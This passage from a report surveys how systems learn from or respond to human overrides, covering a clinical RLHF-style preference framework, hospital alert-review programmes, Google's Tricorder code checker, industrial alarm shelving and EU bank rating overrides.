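In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose a way for systems to learn from overrides. They work at Altitude, a company whose framework grew out of a live deployment in value-based care, the American term for healthcare in which payment depends at least partly on patients' results. They start from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models in which people compare two answers and a model learns to predict which one they prefer. Singh and colleagues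 argue that a clinician who overrides a recommendation provides a similar comparison, between what the system recommended and what the clinician did instead. They therefore object to treating overrides as failures to minimise.

In their framework, a clinician can accept a recommendation, modify it, or reject it and do something else. The system stores the patient's condition, the recommendation, the response, the action taken, the clinician, the payment contract and, later, the patient's outcome.

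Chronic illness would supply many of these records. Singh and colleagues estimate, using numbers they describe as illustrative, that a clinician with 200 patients would receive 400 to 600 recommendations a week and generate 10,000 to 15,000 recorded responses in six months. Over a five-day week, the clinician would receive 80 to 120 recommendations a day on top of other work, so many of the responses might be clicks made with little thought.

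#### Five types of override

Singh and colleagues sort overrides by cause, and each type leads to a different update. Several of their examples involve SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that lower the risk of hospitalisation in heart failure.

| Type | Why the clinician departs from the recommendation | Example | What to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something about the patient that the system doesn't | The patient admits to not taking a medicine, and the chart doesn't show it | The patient information that the system uses |
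| Judgment | The clinician has the same information and disagrees | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6 | The system's estimate of how good the recommendation is |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools | There is no time to counsel the patient until next week | Nothing: engineers leave the case out of the preference data |
| Protocol | A local rule takes precedence | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The system's description of the clinic's rules |
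| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act on the recommendation | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on the drug, and refers the patient to avoid the risk | The system's estimate of the clinician's skill, which may lead to extra support |

Only a judgment override directly changes how highly the system rates the recommendation. If the system treated all five kinds of override the same way, overrides made because a clinic was busy could lead it to rate a good drug poorly.

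Context overrides are much like the information deviations at Alibaba, and both studies support giving the system the missing facts. They differ on overrides that happen because a recommendation is hard to carry out. Sun and colleagues changed the instruction to suit the packers, while Singh and colleagues would keep recommending the drug and help the nurse practitioner learn to prescribe it. Keeping the recommendation makes more sense when the harder option is much better and people can learn to do it, whereas changing it makes more sense when the options differ by only a few cubic centimetres of empty space in a box.

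Real overrides would be hard to sort into these types because clinicians don't label them. A nurse practitioner who refers a patient to a cardiologist may be following a protocol, may disagree with the recommendation, or may never have prescribed the drug, and the recorded action is the same in each case. Singh and colleagues propose inferring the type from patterns across many overrides. Asking clinicians for a reason could help, but they may not give a useful one, like the Boston doctors who picked "other" from the menu and typed nothing. A clinician may also write "clinical judgment" rather than admit inexperience.

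#### The preference formula

To turn overrides into an estimate of how good each action is, Singh and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of choices between two options. It gives every option a score and assumes that people usually choose the one with the higher score, and do so more reliably when the gap is large. For an override, the formula is

$$P(a' \succ r) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(s,a',c) - R(s,r,c)]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

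The left side is the probability that the clinician prefers action *a′* to the recommendation *r*. *R* is the score of an action for a patient in condition *s* under payment contract *c*. The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. β sets how closely choices follow the scores, and Singh and colleagues make it larger for clinicians whom the system estimates to be more skilled.

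With β = 1, the clinician is equally likely to choose either action if the two have equal scores. The probability of choosing the clinician's alternative is 73% if it scores one point higher and 95% if it scores three points higher.

The scores are unknown at first, so during training the software searches for the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible under the formula. Suppose clinicians refer patients to a cardiologist in 75 of 100 similar cases where the system recommended starting the drug. With β = 1, the best-fitting score for referral is higher than the score for starting the drug by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1 points. The result is the same whether or not referral is better for the patients, because the model learns from what clinicians chose.

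An acceptance is harder to interpret because nobody sees what the clinician would have done without the recommendation. Singh and colleagues therefore compare the accepted recommendation with a default action, so their result depends partly on how realistic that default is.

The formula includes the payment contract because the contract can change what clinicians do. If it pays for each visit, a referral brings in money and removes some risk from the referring clinician. If it pays for results, the delay before treatment may cost the organisation money. Including the contract lets the model separate these situations, but a high score can then partly reflect what is good for the organisation's finances. A hospital that wanted to know only which treatment was better for the patient would need to separate the benefit to the patient from the benefit to its finances.

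#### Why a modification can tell more than a rejection

Suppose the system recommends 20 mg of a drug and the doctor prescribes 10 mg. Singh and colleagues argue that this modification carries more information than any other response. It shows that the doctor preferred 10 mg to 20 mg. It also suggests that the recommendation was roughly right, since the doctor kept the drug and changed only the dose. The difference between the action and the recommendation, *a′* − *r*, is −10 mg, which gives a direction for improvement.

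If the doctor instead rejects the drug and refers the patient to a specialist, the system still learns that the doctor preferred a referral. But the override doesn't show whether a lower dose would have been acceptable, and the difference between a referral and a 20 mg dose has no meaningful numerical value. A rejection with no recorded alternative is even less informative, because the formula has no *a′* to compare with the recommendation.

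The argument works best for doses, dates and other quantities. It is less clear how to measure the difference between two drugs, so engineers would have to decide which substitutions count as small. A small change may also mean that the doctor started from the system's number and adjusted it without asking whether it was roughly right.

Sales forecasting offers another reason for caution, because the small adjustments that Fildes and colleagues studied often made forecasts worse. This may not apply to medicine, where a doctor who halves a dose may have a specific reason. Still, a system that prioritized small modifications before checking their results could learn from the least useful overrides.

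Singh and colleagues plan to check the trained model against patients' outcomes, which would catch some of these errors. They acknowledge that this requires careful causal analysis. Selective outcomes are a problem here too, since a patient who goes to hospital while waiting for a cardiologist might have gone even without the wait. They say that validation is under way and that they will report it separately. The framework is therefore a detailed proposal from a company with a commercial interest in the approach, and the paper gives no evidence that it improves recommendations.

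### Updating a score after each override

A much simpler system can also learn from overrides. In *NPO*, Gaikwad and Doke (2025) describe a system for data-centre networks that recommends whether to remove a degraded component, such as a faulty link. An operator can approve the recommendation with a "like", override it, give a neutral response or skip it.

The system keeps a score *R* between 0 and 1 for each kind of situation, and updates it after every response:

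$$R_{\text{new}} = R + \eta\,(y - R)$$

Here *y* is the target, which is 1 for a like, 0 for an override and something in between for the other responses. The learning rate η sets how far the score moves towards the target each time. Suppose a recommendation has a score of 0.80 and η is 0.2. After one override, the new score is

$$0.80 + 0.2\,(0 - 0.80) = 0.64$$

A like would have raised it to 0.84. Over many responses, the score approaches the operators' recent approval rate. If they like a recommendation 70% of the time and override it the other 30%, its score will stay around 0.7.

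The system displays a recommendation only if its score passes a threshold, which can be 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. With a threshold of 0.7, the single override above would hide the recommendation the next time the same situation came up, but operators would still see it with a threshold of 0.6.

The system also adjusts the threshold, using a method called *Thompson sampling*. For each of the five thresholds, it counts the likes and overrides that followed its use. Before each decision, it randomly draws a plausible success rate for each threshold based on those counts, then uses the threshold with the highest draw. Draws for a threshold with 90 likes and 10 overrides will be close to 90%, while draws for one with two likes and one override will vary widely, so the system will sometimes try the less-tested threshold and learn more about it. Over time, it settles on the thresholds that bring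 the most likes and the fewest overrides.

These counts leave out useful recommendations that operators never saw, so they are an incomplete guide to choosing a threshold. A threshold of 0.9 can produce excellent counts because the system displays only the safest suggestions.

Gaikwad and Doke limit what the system can learn by making it follow a separate set of fixed safety rules, such as a ban on removing links where the network has little spare capacity. Overrides can't change those rules, but they can teach the system to be more cautious within them. If the rules allow removing a lightly used link but operators keep refusing to do so during off-peak hours, the score for that situation falls and the system becomes less likely to suggest the removal.

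The update is quick and easy to inspect, but it treats all overrides alike. Rejecting a removal because the repair crew has gone home lowers the score as much as rejecting one because the diagnosis is wrong. Under Singh and colleagues' scheme, the first would count as a workflow override and leave the score unchanged.

Gaikwad and Doke call their work a proof of concept and test it with simulated operators. Disagreement between the system and the operators fell when the system learned from overrides, and stagnated when it didn't learn from feedback. The threshold settled at around 0.7 to 0.8. Adjusting the threshold to earn more reward wasn't enough, and both reward and agreement improved only when overrides also triggered retraining. But the simulated operators respond to the gap between the system's score and a built-in correct score, with some randomness added. Their overrides therefore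 contain information about the right answer by design, while it is disputed whether real operators' overrides do.

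## The view that frequent overrides are a fault report: hospital alert reviews

In Gaikwad and Doke's system for data-centre networks, each override immediately lowers a recommendation's score, whatever the operator's reason. People who see frequent overrides as a fault report want a slower process, in which someone checks the rule for defects before anyone retrains it or blames its users.

Proponents of this view argue that if one doctor rejects an alert her colleagues follow, the reason probably lies with her or her patients, but if hundreds of people in different jobs reject it, the likeliest cause is the alert itself. Vanderbilt Health, a hospital system in Nashville, Tennessee, gives the example of an alert for a cardiac rehabilitation programme. Training staff to heed it would have achieved nothing, because the programme no longer existed.

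Retraining at once can also go wrong, as it could with Leuven's blood-thinner alert. Vanderbilt's flu-shot reminders appeared even while patients were under anaesthesia, when nobody was going to act on them. They needed to stop only in the operating theatre, because the same reminders make sense in a clinic.

In *Reducing Alert Burden in Electronic Health Records*, McGreevey, Mallozzi and colleagues (2020) set out recommendations from four American health systems. They describe an override as both a decision about one patient and a signal to the organisation. They recommend that a committee regularly review any alert that exceeds the organisation's limits, and they advise against removing such alerts automatically. They know of no agreed acceptable override rate, so each hospital has to choose its own limit.

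### Clickbusters at Vanderbilt

Vanderbilt's alert review programme, Clickbusters, ran for two rounds of about three months each in 2020. McCoy, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, report that before the programme the hospital had 419 alerts, which appeared 488,425 times a week. About 43,000 of these were pop-ups that interrupted someone's work. Staff accepted 9.1% of the pop-ups and 1.5% of all alerts.

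The hospital already trained some clinicians to build and edit content in its record software, and the organisers recruited mainly from this group. Eight people took part in the first round and 20 in the second. Four did both, so there were 24 participants in all. Five of the 24 had no certificate in building alerts, so technical staff made their changes for them.

To help participants choose, the organisers sorted the alerts into 141 groups and gave each a burden score: the number of times its alerts appeared in a week, plus ten times the number of pop-ups that staff overrode. The flu vaccination alerts appeared 39,740 times and staff overrode 6,681 pop-ups, so the score was 39,740 + 66,810 = 106,550, the 11th highest. Each participant then worked through ten steps:

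1. Read the alert's logic, including when it appears and what it asks for.
2. Look at how often it appears and how often people accept it, by department, specialty and type of user.
3. Search the project records for who built it, why, and what has changed since.
4. See it as its users do. Read a sample of cases, especially rejected ones, along with the comments people typed when overriding, and write personally to those who get the alert most.
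5. Check the clinical evidence, and ask both specialists and the people who receive the alert.
6. Decide whether the alert should exist at all, then list possible improvements.
7. Discuss these with clinical and technical leaders.
8. Make one or a few changes in a development copy of the software.
9. Test the alert and release it.
10. Measure the effect and share the results.

The override figures come in at the second step, but the participant doesn't decide anything until the sixth. Testing then checks that the alert appears when it should, and only then. McCoy and colleagues also recommend having peers review the change, keeping the old version in case the hospital needs to restore it, and confirming on release day that the change went live. For a riskier change, a hospital can try the new version on a small group of users first.

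Participants reviewed 84 alerts. They modified 42, switched off 10 and left 32 unchanged. They had some reason to find fault, because the organisers offered prizes and 11 of the 15 basic points available for each alert came from designing, building and evaluating a change. They still left 38% of the alerts unchanged, which supports inspecting an alert before removing it.

The hospital counted 71,227 fewer alerts a week. McCoy and colleagues report this as a 15.43% reduction, a figure they got by adding the percentages for the two rounds. The drop is 14.6% of the original weekly total. To account for the pandemic and other outside changes, they looked at alerts nobody had modified. If those appeared 20% less often after a round, the researchers credited the programme with only 80% of the drop in the modified alerts.

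Two details make the result less impressive. A single unnecessary alert about chronic care management accounted for 40,813 of the 71,227, or 57%. The researchers call the reduction "clicks busted", but it is larger than the total number of weekly pop-ups before the programme, so many of the alerts that disappeared can't have been pop-ups, and some may have needed only a glance.

The chronic care alert does support asking the people who receive alerts, because the participant who caught it was a primary care doctor, one of the five without a builder's certificate.

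### Repairs at two other hospitals

*Reducing Interruptive Alert Burden Using Quality Improvement Methodology* (Chaparro, Hussain and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar project at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Columbus, Ohio. The hospital had nearly 170 different pop-ups, but 25 of them accounted for 90% of the pop-ups shown, so the team started with those.

One repair began with complaints from users. The team had put a badge with thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons in the corner of its pop-ups, and clicking either icon opened a one-question survey. The responses showed that emergency doctors were getting an alert meant only for doctors on the inpatient wards. The alert's logic checked where the patient was but not where the doctor worked, so it counted emergency doctors as ward staff if they signed in after the patient was admitted. The team fixed the problem quickly.

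In an override log, those emergency doctors might have seemed to be ignoring a warning about an admitted patient, but the complaint explained their reason. Still, the hospital couldn't have relied on complaints alone. In six months it got only 127 survey responses, 89 of them critical, and they concerned just 14 alerts.

The team also sorted its records by patient and by doctor, which revealed faults that an average would hide. One alert had appeared several hundred times for a single patient because it would stop only after a nurse completed some documentation, which nobody had done. The doctors who kept dismissing it had no way of knowing this. Another alert went to a handful of people in one specialty nearly half the times it appeared. It conflicted with the way they worked, so the team changed it to fit.

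Jurong Health Campus, a group of hospitals and clinics in Singapore, narrowed its allergy alerts in stages. *Optimizing Best Practice Advisory alerts in electronic medical records* (Ng, Kansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that the alerts originally appeared when anyone opened the ordering screen for a patient whose allergies nobody had reviewed, even just to read it. The group first delayed the alerts until someone entered an order, then limited them to medication orders. It stopped showing them to nurses and allied health staff, who had no authority to verify allergies, and started showing them to dentists, whom the original design had left out by mistake.

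Inspecting the rule revealed the mistake about the dentists, which override records could not have shown because people who never see an alert can't override it. Nationwide found the same kind of error in an alert that left out fellows, who are doctors in specialist training.

The three programmes counted different things, so their percentages don't rank them.

| | Vanderbilt | Nationwide Children's | Jurong |
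|---|---|---|---|
| What the hospital counted | All alerts, per week | Pop-ups shown to doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, per week | Pop-ups shown to all clinical staff, per month |
| Count before | 488,425 | 7,250 | 297,178 |
| Reduction | 71,227 (about 15%) | 2,850 (39%) | 177,085 (59.6%) |
| Scope of the changes | 52 alerts changed or switched off | The 25 most frequent pop-ups | 7 pop-ups |
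| Dates | March to September 2020 | First changes in March 2018, new level by October 2018 | 2018 compared with 2021 |
| Checks for harm | None reported | Tobacco histories, signed admission orders | Catheter infections, serious safety events |

Jurong's alert volume fell even though the number of different alerts grew from 54 to 360. Ng and colleagues also report that the share of pop-ups that staff acted on rose from 8% to 54.7%, which would be a much better result than a fall in volume. But the 8% seems inconsistent with their other data. The seven types of pop-up that the hospital changed made up about 81% of the total in 2018, and the researchers report that staff acted on 32.6% of those pop-ups. Those alone would make the overall share at least 26%.

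Some of the rise may not reflect any change in behaviour. In 2018 nurses received about 69,000 alerts a month from the seven pop-ups and acted on almost none, since many were allergy alerts that they couldn't resolve. By 2021 they received 183 a month. Removing those alerts from the count raises the percentage even if every doctor responds as before. "Action" also means only that someone chose an option other than dismissing the alert. Ng and colleagues didn't check whether people followed through, which matters because the Boston doctors studied by Slight and colleagues often promised monitoring that never took place.

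### Who should own an alert

A hospital can accumulate alerts that nobody feels responsible for. To prevent this, Jurong requires a clinical leader for every new alert. The leader has to make sure that the alert fits the way people work and that someone re-examines it after launch. The request for the alert must also include what the hospital will measure.

McGreevey and colleagues recommend setting the dates of the first and later reviews before anyone builds the alert. Because people often request alerts that a different group will receive, they want both requesters and recipients in the discussion. The participants they list include doctors, nurses, pharmacists, software analysts, safety officers and lawyers. They also want the committee to have the power to decide, since a purely advisory one slows the process.

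A named owner may not stay long. McGreevey and colleagues give an average tenure of 5.5 years for hospital leaders and say that senior medical leadership often changes every year. A hospital would probably do better to assign each alert to a post rather than a person, and to keep a written record of why the alert exists. A regular review schedule also helps. Vanderbilt requires each alert to be reviewed once or twice a year, and a Clickbusters review often met that requirement.

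The people who deal with most of the alerts may still have no say in reviewing them. Jurong left junior doctors out of its review group because they changed posts too often and had too many other commitments, although Ng and colleagues acknowledge that junior doctors enter most prescriptions.

Owners can catch some faults before an alert produces any overrides. McGreevey and colleagues recommend running a new alert in silent mode, where the software records when the alert would have appeared but shows nothing to staff. Reviewers can then estimate its *precision*, the share of its warnings that are correct. If a silent alert for sepsis goes off 200 times and 30 of the patients have sepsis, its precision is 15%. McGreevey and colleagues argue that an alert should interrupt people only as forcefully as its precision justifies, so a note in the margin might suit this one better than a pop-up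 that staff must give a reason for overriding. A dangerous condition can justify more interruption at the same precision.

### Missed warnings and patient outcomes

Removing alerts helps only if staff didn't need them. McCoy and colleagues report no patient outcomes. McGreevey and colleagues say it is extremely challenging to trace a safety event to the removal of one alert.

Nationwide came closest to a clean test when it switched off a reminder to review the tobacco history of patients aged 13 and over, which doctors had rarely accepted, and tracked how often they did the review. The rate didn't change, so the reminder apparently had no effect. The hospital also let consulting doctors permanently defer an alert about signing admission orders within 24 hours, and kept the alert from reappearing for an hour. Afterwards, the share of orders signed on time fell slightly, so that alert may have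 been useful as well as annoying.

Jurong removed a reminder about urinary catheters left in for more than three days. Staff often overrode it, and infection specialists thought teaching would work better. Catheter infections then rose from 3.39 to 4.26 per 1,000 catheter days in intensive care and from 2.68 to 3.57 in the community hospital (a catheter day is one patient with a catheter for one day). Neither increase was statistically significant, and Ng and colleagues conclude that the reduction in alerts was not associated with worse clinical outcomes.

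That conclusion is too reassuring, because the hospital had little chance of detecting harm on this scale. Under the usual statistical assumptions, it would have needed roughly 80,000 catheter days in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 3.39 to 4.26. A unit with 20 catheterised patients at all times would take about 11 years to collect that many. The data therefore don't show whether removing the reminder caused infections. The hospital also found no serious safety event linked to the changes, but it counted only reported events that may have caused permanent harm.

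Data from Penn Medicine, one of McGreevey and colleagues' four health systems, allow a rough check on whether cutting medication alerts also removes useful warnings. Pharmacy residents there examined the evidence behind the 20 most frequent medication alerts and recommended which to keep, edit or retire. Between July 2017 and August 2018, monthly alerts fell by 23%, from 675,613 to 521,005, but the override rate fell only from 94.6% to 92.9%. The published counts imply that staff heeded about 33,000 alerts a month before the review and 34,000 after it, so most of the reduction came from alerts they would have overridden. However, another hospital had joined the system by then, adding about 215,000 orders a month, and heeded alerts fell from about 2.7 to 2.4 per 100 orders. Either the review removed a few warnings that staff would have used, or the new hospital's orders triggered fewer such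 warnings.

Penn's override rate is a problem for the fault-report view. If a few defective alerts had caused most of the overrides, repairing them should have lowered the rate by much more than 1.7 points. The remaining alerts may have had faults too, or staff may have got used to dismissing whatever appeared. An earlier project that McGreevey and colleagues cite hid alerts for 18 pairs of drugs and cut alert volume by 10.3%, but the override rate stayed at 96.7%.

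Several of the reductions lasted for months or longer. Nationwide's alert volume stayed lower from October 2018 and fell further in spring 2019, even after the hospital introduced several new alerts. Alerts per 1,000 logged-in staff hours also fell, so the drop wasn't just because fewer people were using the system. Jurong measured the whole of 2021, after two years of changes. The Clickbusters results cover only the period around the two rounds, so they can't show whether the volume later rose again.

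None of these totals includes alerts that should have appeared and didn't. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions at several healthcare organisations. Some alerts appeared when they shouldn't have, and others failed to appear when they were needed. An alert that fails to appear produces no overrides, and nobody complains about it. Hospitals can look for such faults by screening their alerts instead of waiting for overrides. Researchers mostly from the Mayo Clinic have worked on a screening method for pop-ups (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*).

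### Changes suggested by software

Reviews like these take a lot of staff time. The Clickbusters organisers spent about 120 hours preparing the materials and data, and participants spent from two hours to more than 20. Researchers at Vanderbilt have since tried using software to propose the changes, with people judging them.

*Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* describes a model trained on 2,991,823 alerts shown at Vanderbilt in 2019 and 2020 to predict how users would respond. When the best version compared an alert that a user accepted with one that a user didn't, it ranked the accepted alert as more likely to be accepted about 92% of the time. The researchers then used techniques that show which facts about a case drove a prediction. For example, if the model predicted that doctors would reject an alert whenever the patient was in a certain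 unit, the suggestion would be to stop showing it there.

The method yielded 96 helpful suggestions, which would have prevented 278,807 alert appearances, or 9.3%. A suggestion counted as helpful if it at least partly matched a change the hospital had already made, or if it was clinically correct. The human check is essential because the model predicts what users will do, and they may be rejecting a correct warning. Some of the suggestions pointed to problems with workflow or training, which hiding the alert wouldn't solve.

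A language model can also suggest changes to an alert from its written logic, without override records. Liu, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, gave ChatGPT the logic of seven alerts from Clickbusters and asked what it would add or exclude. Five clinical experts then rated its 36 suggestions alongside 29 that people had made during the programme, without knowing which came from ChatGPT. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

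Nine of the 20 highest-rated suggestions came from ChatGPT. On average, though, the experts rated its suggestions 1.8 out of 5 for whether they could accept them without edits, compared with 2.8 for the human ones. Even the human average was below the midpoint of the scale, so most suggestions from either source needed more work. For usefulness, the averages were 2.7 for ChatGPT and 3.5 for humans. The suggestion with the highest acceptance rating, 4.8, came from a person who proposed sending an anaesthesia alert to fellows as well. ChatGPT was given only a summary of the logic, so it had little way to identify who was missing from that hospital's list.

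Override comments are another possible source of suggestions. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to summarise the comments that people leave when they override. Such summaries would save reviewers some of the reading in the fourth Clickbusters step.

Some of ChatGPT's suggestions show why a person should check them before they are used. One named a drug, "etanerfigut", that doesn't seem to exist. Another proposed excluding patients on chemotherapy or radiation treatment from an alert that warns doctors against giving live-virus vaccines to people with weakened immune systems. The experts rated this suggestion 4.5 for usefulness but only 2.6 for acceptance without edits. It identified the right patients, but applying the exclusion literally would have turned off the warning for people who especially needed it.

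## Set limits on exceptions in software, industrial plants and banks

The hospital reviews relied heavily on volunteers and committees, and each hospital chose its own limit on overrides. Google, process plants and European banks have made parts of that work mandatory. Google can switch off a warning that gets too many complaints. Plants put time limits on silenced alarms, and EU law requires banks to check what happened to borrowers whose ratings their staff overrode.

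### Google's code checker

Google's Tricorder system looks for likely errors in program code without running it, a technique called static analysis. It posts warnings as comments in the tool engineers use to review one another's changes. In *Tricorder* (2015), Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues describe about 30 analysers, each a program that looks for a particular family of problems.

An engineer who dislikes a warning can click "Not useful", which brings up a link for filing a bug report with the team that owns the analyser. A reviewer who agrees with the warning can click "Please fix", and the author of the code can click "Apply fix" to accept a correction that the analyser supplies. If *N*, *P* and *A* are the numbers of these three clicks, then

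$$\text{not-useful rate} = \frac{N}{N + P + A}$$

An analyser with 12 "Not useful" clicks, 60 "Please fix" and 28 "Apply fix" has a rate of 12%. At 10% or more, Google puts the analyser on probation, and its author must show progress towards solving the problem. Above 25%, Google may switch it off immediately, though the Tricorder team usually helps the author repair it. The written policy later became stricter. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team disables an analyser above 10% until its authors improve it, and has rarely had to disable one permanently.

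The policy counts a warning as an *effective false positive* if the engineer chooses not to act on it. This includes a warning about a real bug that the engineer misunderstands and doesn't act on, but not a mistaken warning if the engineer makes the change anyway because it makes the code easier to read. Google's book on software engineering, on the Abseil website, explains that people react to a correct warning they have misread as they would to a wrong one.

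This is the fault-report view with the burden of proof on whoever wrote the warning, and it led to repairs that teams would have missed if they had blamed the users. One check flagged calls that used other placeholders in a text-formatting function that accepts only %s. About once a week, an engineer reported that the check was wrong, but it was right every time. The team rewrote the message to say that only %s works, and the complaints stopped. For another analyser, 75% of the bug reports came from people misreading the message.

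The clicks miss some effective false positives, because an engineer who silently ignores a warning produces one without clicking. On an average day in the 2015 data, Tricorder produced 93,000 findings, which drew 716 "Please fix" clicks and 48 "Not useful" clicks. Most findings were about unchanged lines, and the tool hides those findings by default. Google couldn't measure how many of the rest anyone saw, so it couldn't calculate an override rate. Sadowski and colleagues describe the clicks as a good signal of annoyance, which is a weaker claim than saying they measure whether warnings are correct.

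According to the 2018 article, Sadowski chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seems to suit developers and matches the limit for similar systems at other companies.

In late 2014, the overall not-useful rate was typically around 5%, or under 4% excluding analysers on probation. By January 2018, engineers were clicking "Not useful" about 250 times a day, compared with more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks and about 3,000 applied fixes. "Not useful" clicks were therefore roughly 3% of the total. The fall could reflect better warnings, the removal of unpopular ones, or more use of the "Apply fix" button.

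One analyser, DocComments, checks the documentation that programmers write inside their code. It began on probation, and its developer worked to get the rate below 10%. In week 24 of 2014 a new bug caused a sharp rise in complaints. The developer traced it using the click logs and bug reports, but engineers had to put up with it for about nine weeks, until the developer released a fix in week 33.

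Google also removed a kind of standing exception. Its earlier tools let each engineer hide warnings, and Objective-C programmers had hidden everything from a style checker that was applying C++ rules to their code. After Google removed personal settings, they reported the problem and the team fixed it. Whole projects can still choose which analysers to run.

A policy like this could remove a correct warning because people dislike it. Engineers sometimes leave a real bug alone because fixing it would be risky or take a lot of work, and the policy counts that against the warning too. Google can tolerate this partly because most of its code runs on its own servers, where it can fix bugs easily after release. A chemical plant may not be able to fix a problem it missed before someone gets hurt.

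### Alarms and bypasses in industrial plants

Operators of refineries and chemical plants watch hundreds or thousands of measurements, and alarms alert them when one needs attention. Two documents guide much of the industry's practice: EEMUA 191, from a British association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm must indicate an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator, so a signal that requires no response shouldn't be an alarm.

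Plants apply this test through *alarm rationalisation*. Operators and engineers record what could cause each alarm, what the operator should do, how long the operator has to do it, and what happens if nobody responds. They set each alarm's priority based on the consequences and the time available, and delete alarms that fail the test.

A plant can also choose an alarm threshold based on how long operators need to respond, without waiting for overrides. Suppose a pump raises the level in a tank by 2% of its capacity each minute, and an operator needs ten minutes to notice the alarm, reach a valve and close it. The level will rise by 20% of capacity in that time, so the alarm must sound at 80% or below to prevent a spill. If operators keep dismissing it at 80%, the plant can slow the pump or install a faster valve, but it can't safely move the alarm to 95%.

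Both documents also set targets for the system as a whole. Under EEMUA 191, an average of less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes in normal running is very likely to be acceptable. ISA-18.2 recommends that the ten most frequent alarms make up no more than about 5% of the total. At Nationwide Children's Hospital, the most frequent pop-ups made up a far larger share.

#### Silencing an alarm for a limited time

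A normally useful alarm can become temporarily useless, for example when a faulty sensor keeps triggering it. ISA-18.2 lets an operator *shelve* such an alarm, which silences it temporarily. The control system must limit how long shelving lasts, show operators a list of shelved alarms, and record each use. When the time runs out, the alarm comes back unless someone shelves it again. ISA-18.2 sets a target of zero alarms suppressed outside an approved procedure.

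Bypassing a safety function needs tighter control because the function acts without waiting for an operator. For instance, a high-pressure trip shuts down a reactor automatically, and a technician may need to bypass it to test the sensor. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, calls for authorisation and for other protective measures while the function is bypassed, such as someone watching the pressure gauge.

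In the US, the workplace safety regulator OSHA's process safety standard requires plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to have written procedures for managing changes to equipment and processes. Before making a change, the plant must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety, how long it will be needed and who must authorise it. OSHA's guidance on the standard recommends that plants set and monitor time limits for temporary changes, which otherwise tend to become permanent.

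#### The Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on 20 April 2010 and killed 11 people. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told federal investigators that July that the rig's general alarm had been in "inhibited" mode for about a year. Sensors still reported fire or gas to a control panel but no longer automatically set off the alarm across the rig. According to Williams, managers didn't want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. He also testified that a supervisor had told him a gas safety system in the driller's cabin had been in bypass for five years.

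Transocean, the rig's owner, replied that the alarm setting was deliberate and followed accepted maritime practice. But the US Coast Guard's 2011 investigation report listed bypassed gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems among the rig's safety failures.

Because of the alarm setting, a general warning depended on someone on the bridge deciding to sound it. Nobody can say how many people an automatic alarm would have saved, and the setting didn't cause the blowout, which began with a failure to seal the well and a misread pressure test. If Williams's account is right, repeated false alarms led to a standing exception instead of a repair. An expiry date on the exception would have made managers decide again, perhaps dozens of times that year, whether to fix the detectors or keep the alarm off.

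### Rating overrides in banks

Some EU banks have permission to use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default. The model gives each borrower a grade, and a better grade generally lets the bank hold less capital against the loan. Staff may override the grade, so they can reduce the bank's capital requirement by grading borrowers too generously.

The EBA, the EU's banking authority, quotes Article 172(3) of the Capital Requirements Regulation in an answer about these models. The article requires banks to document when human judgement may override a model's inputs or outputs, and who may approve this. Banks must record each override and who was responsible. They must also analyse how loans with overridden ratings performed, including those whose ratings a particular person overrode.

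Suppose a model puts 400 businesses in a grade where 2% default each year, and analysts move them all to a grade where 1% do. About eight of the 400 will default in the next year if the model was right, and about four if the analysts were. Nine defaults would be strong evidence that the upgrades were too generous, if the year was otherwise normal.

The analysis by person is much weaker. For an analyst who upgraded only 25 of these businesses, the chance of no defaults in a year is about 60% if the model was right and 78% if the analyst was right. A year without defaults is therefore weak evidence that the analyst was right. Similarly, the bail study couldn't be used to grade individual judges reliably.

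Banks often have an advantage over courts because they can check both upgrades and downgrades. A borrower who already has a loan will repay or default whichever grade the bank assigns. But when an override decides whether someone gets a loan at all, the bank sees outcomes only for the people it lends to.

#### European guidance

The EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment of defaulted assets* (2017), which the EBA still lists as applicable, permit overrides of both the inputs and the outputs of a rating. Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) reproduces the relevant section. The guidelines also require banks to set a maximum acceptable override rate for each model, act when overrides exceed it, and improve models that are often overridden. Banks should limit overrides that lower the estimated risk, but the guidelines don't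 ask for limits on those that raise it. This difference makes sense for a regulator that wants banks to hold enough capital, though a bank that only ever raised its estimates would make its ratings less accurate.

Recent European revisions have mostly concerned other parts of the system:

- In July 2025 the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, revised its guide to internal models. The ECB lists a new section on machine learning and refined expectations for validation and internal audit among the main changes.
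- In June 2026 it removed material on a separate risk measure, the credit conversion factor, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*.
- On 30 March 2026 the EBA issued draft standards on which model changes need a supervisor's approval, as Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA streamlines supervisory approvals for IRB model changes* (2026) reports.

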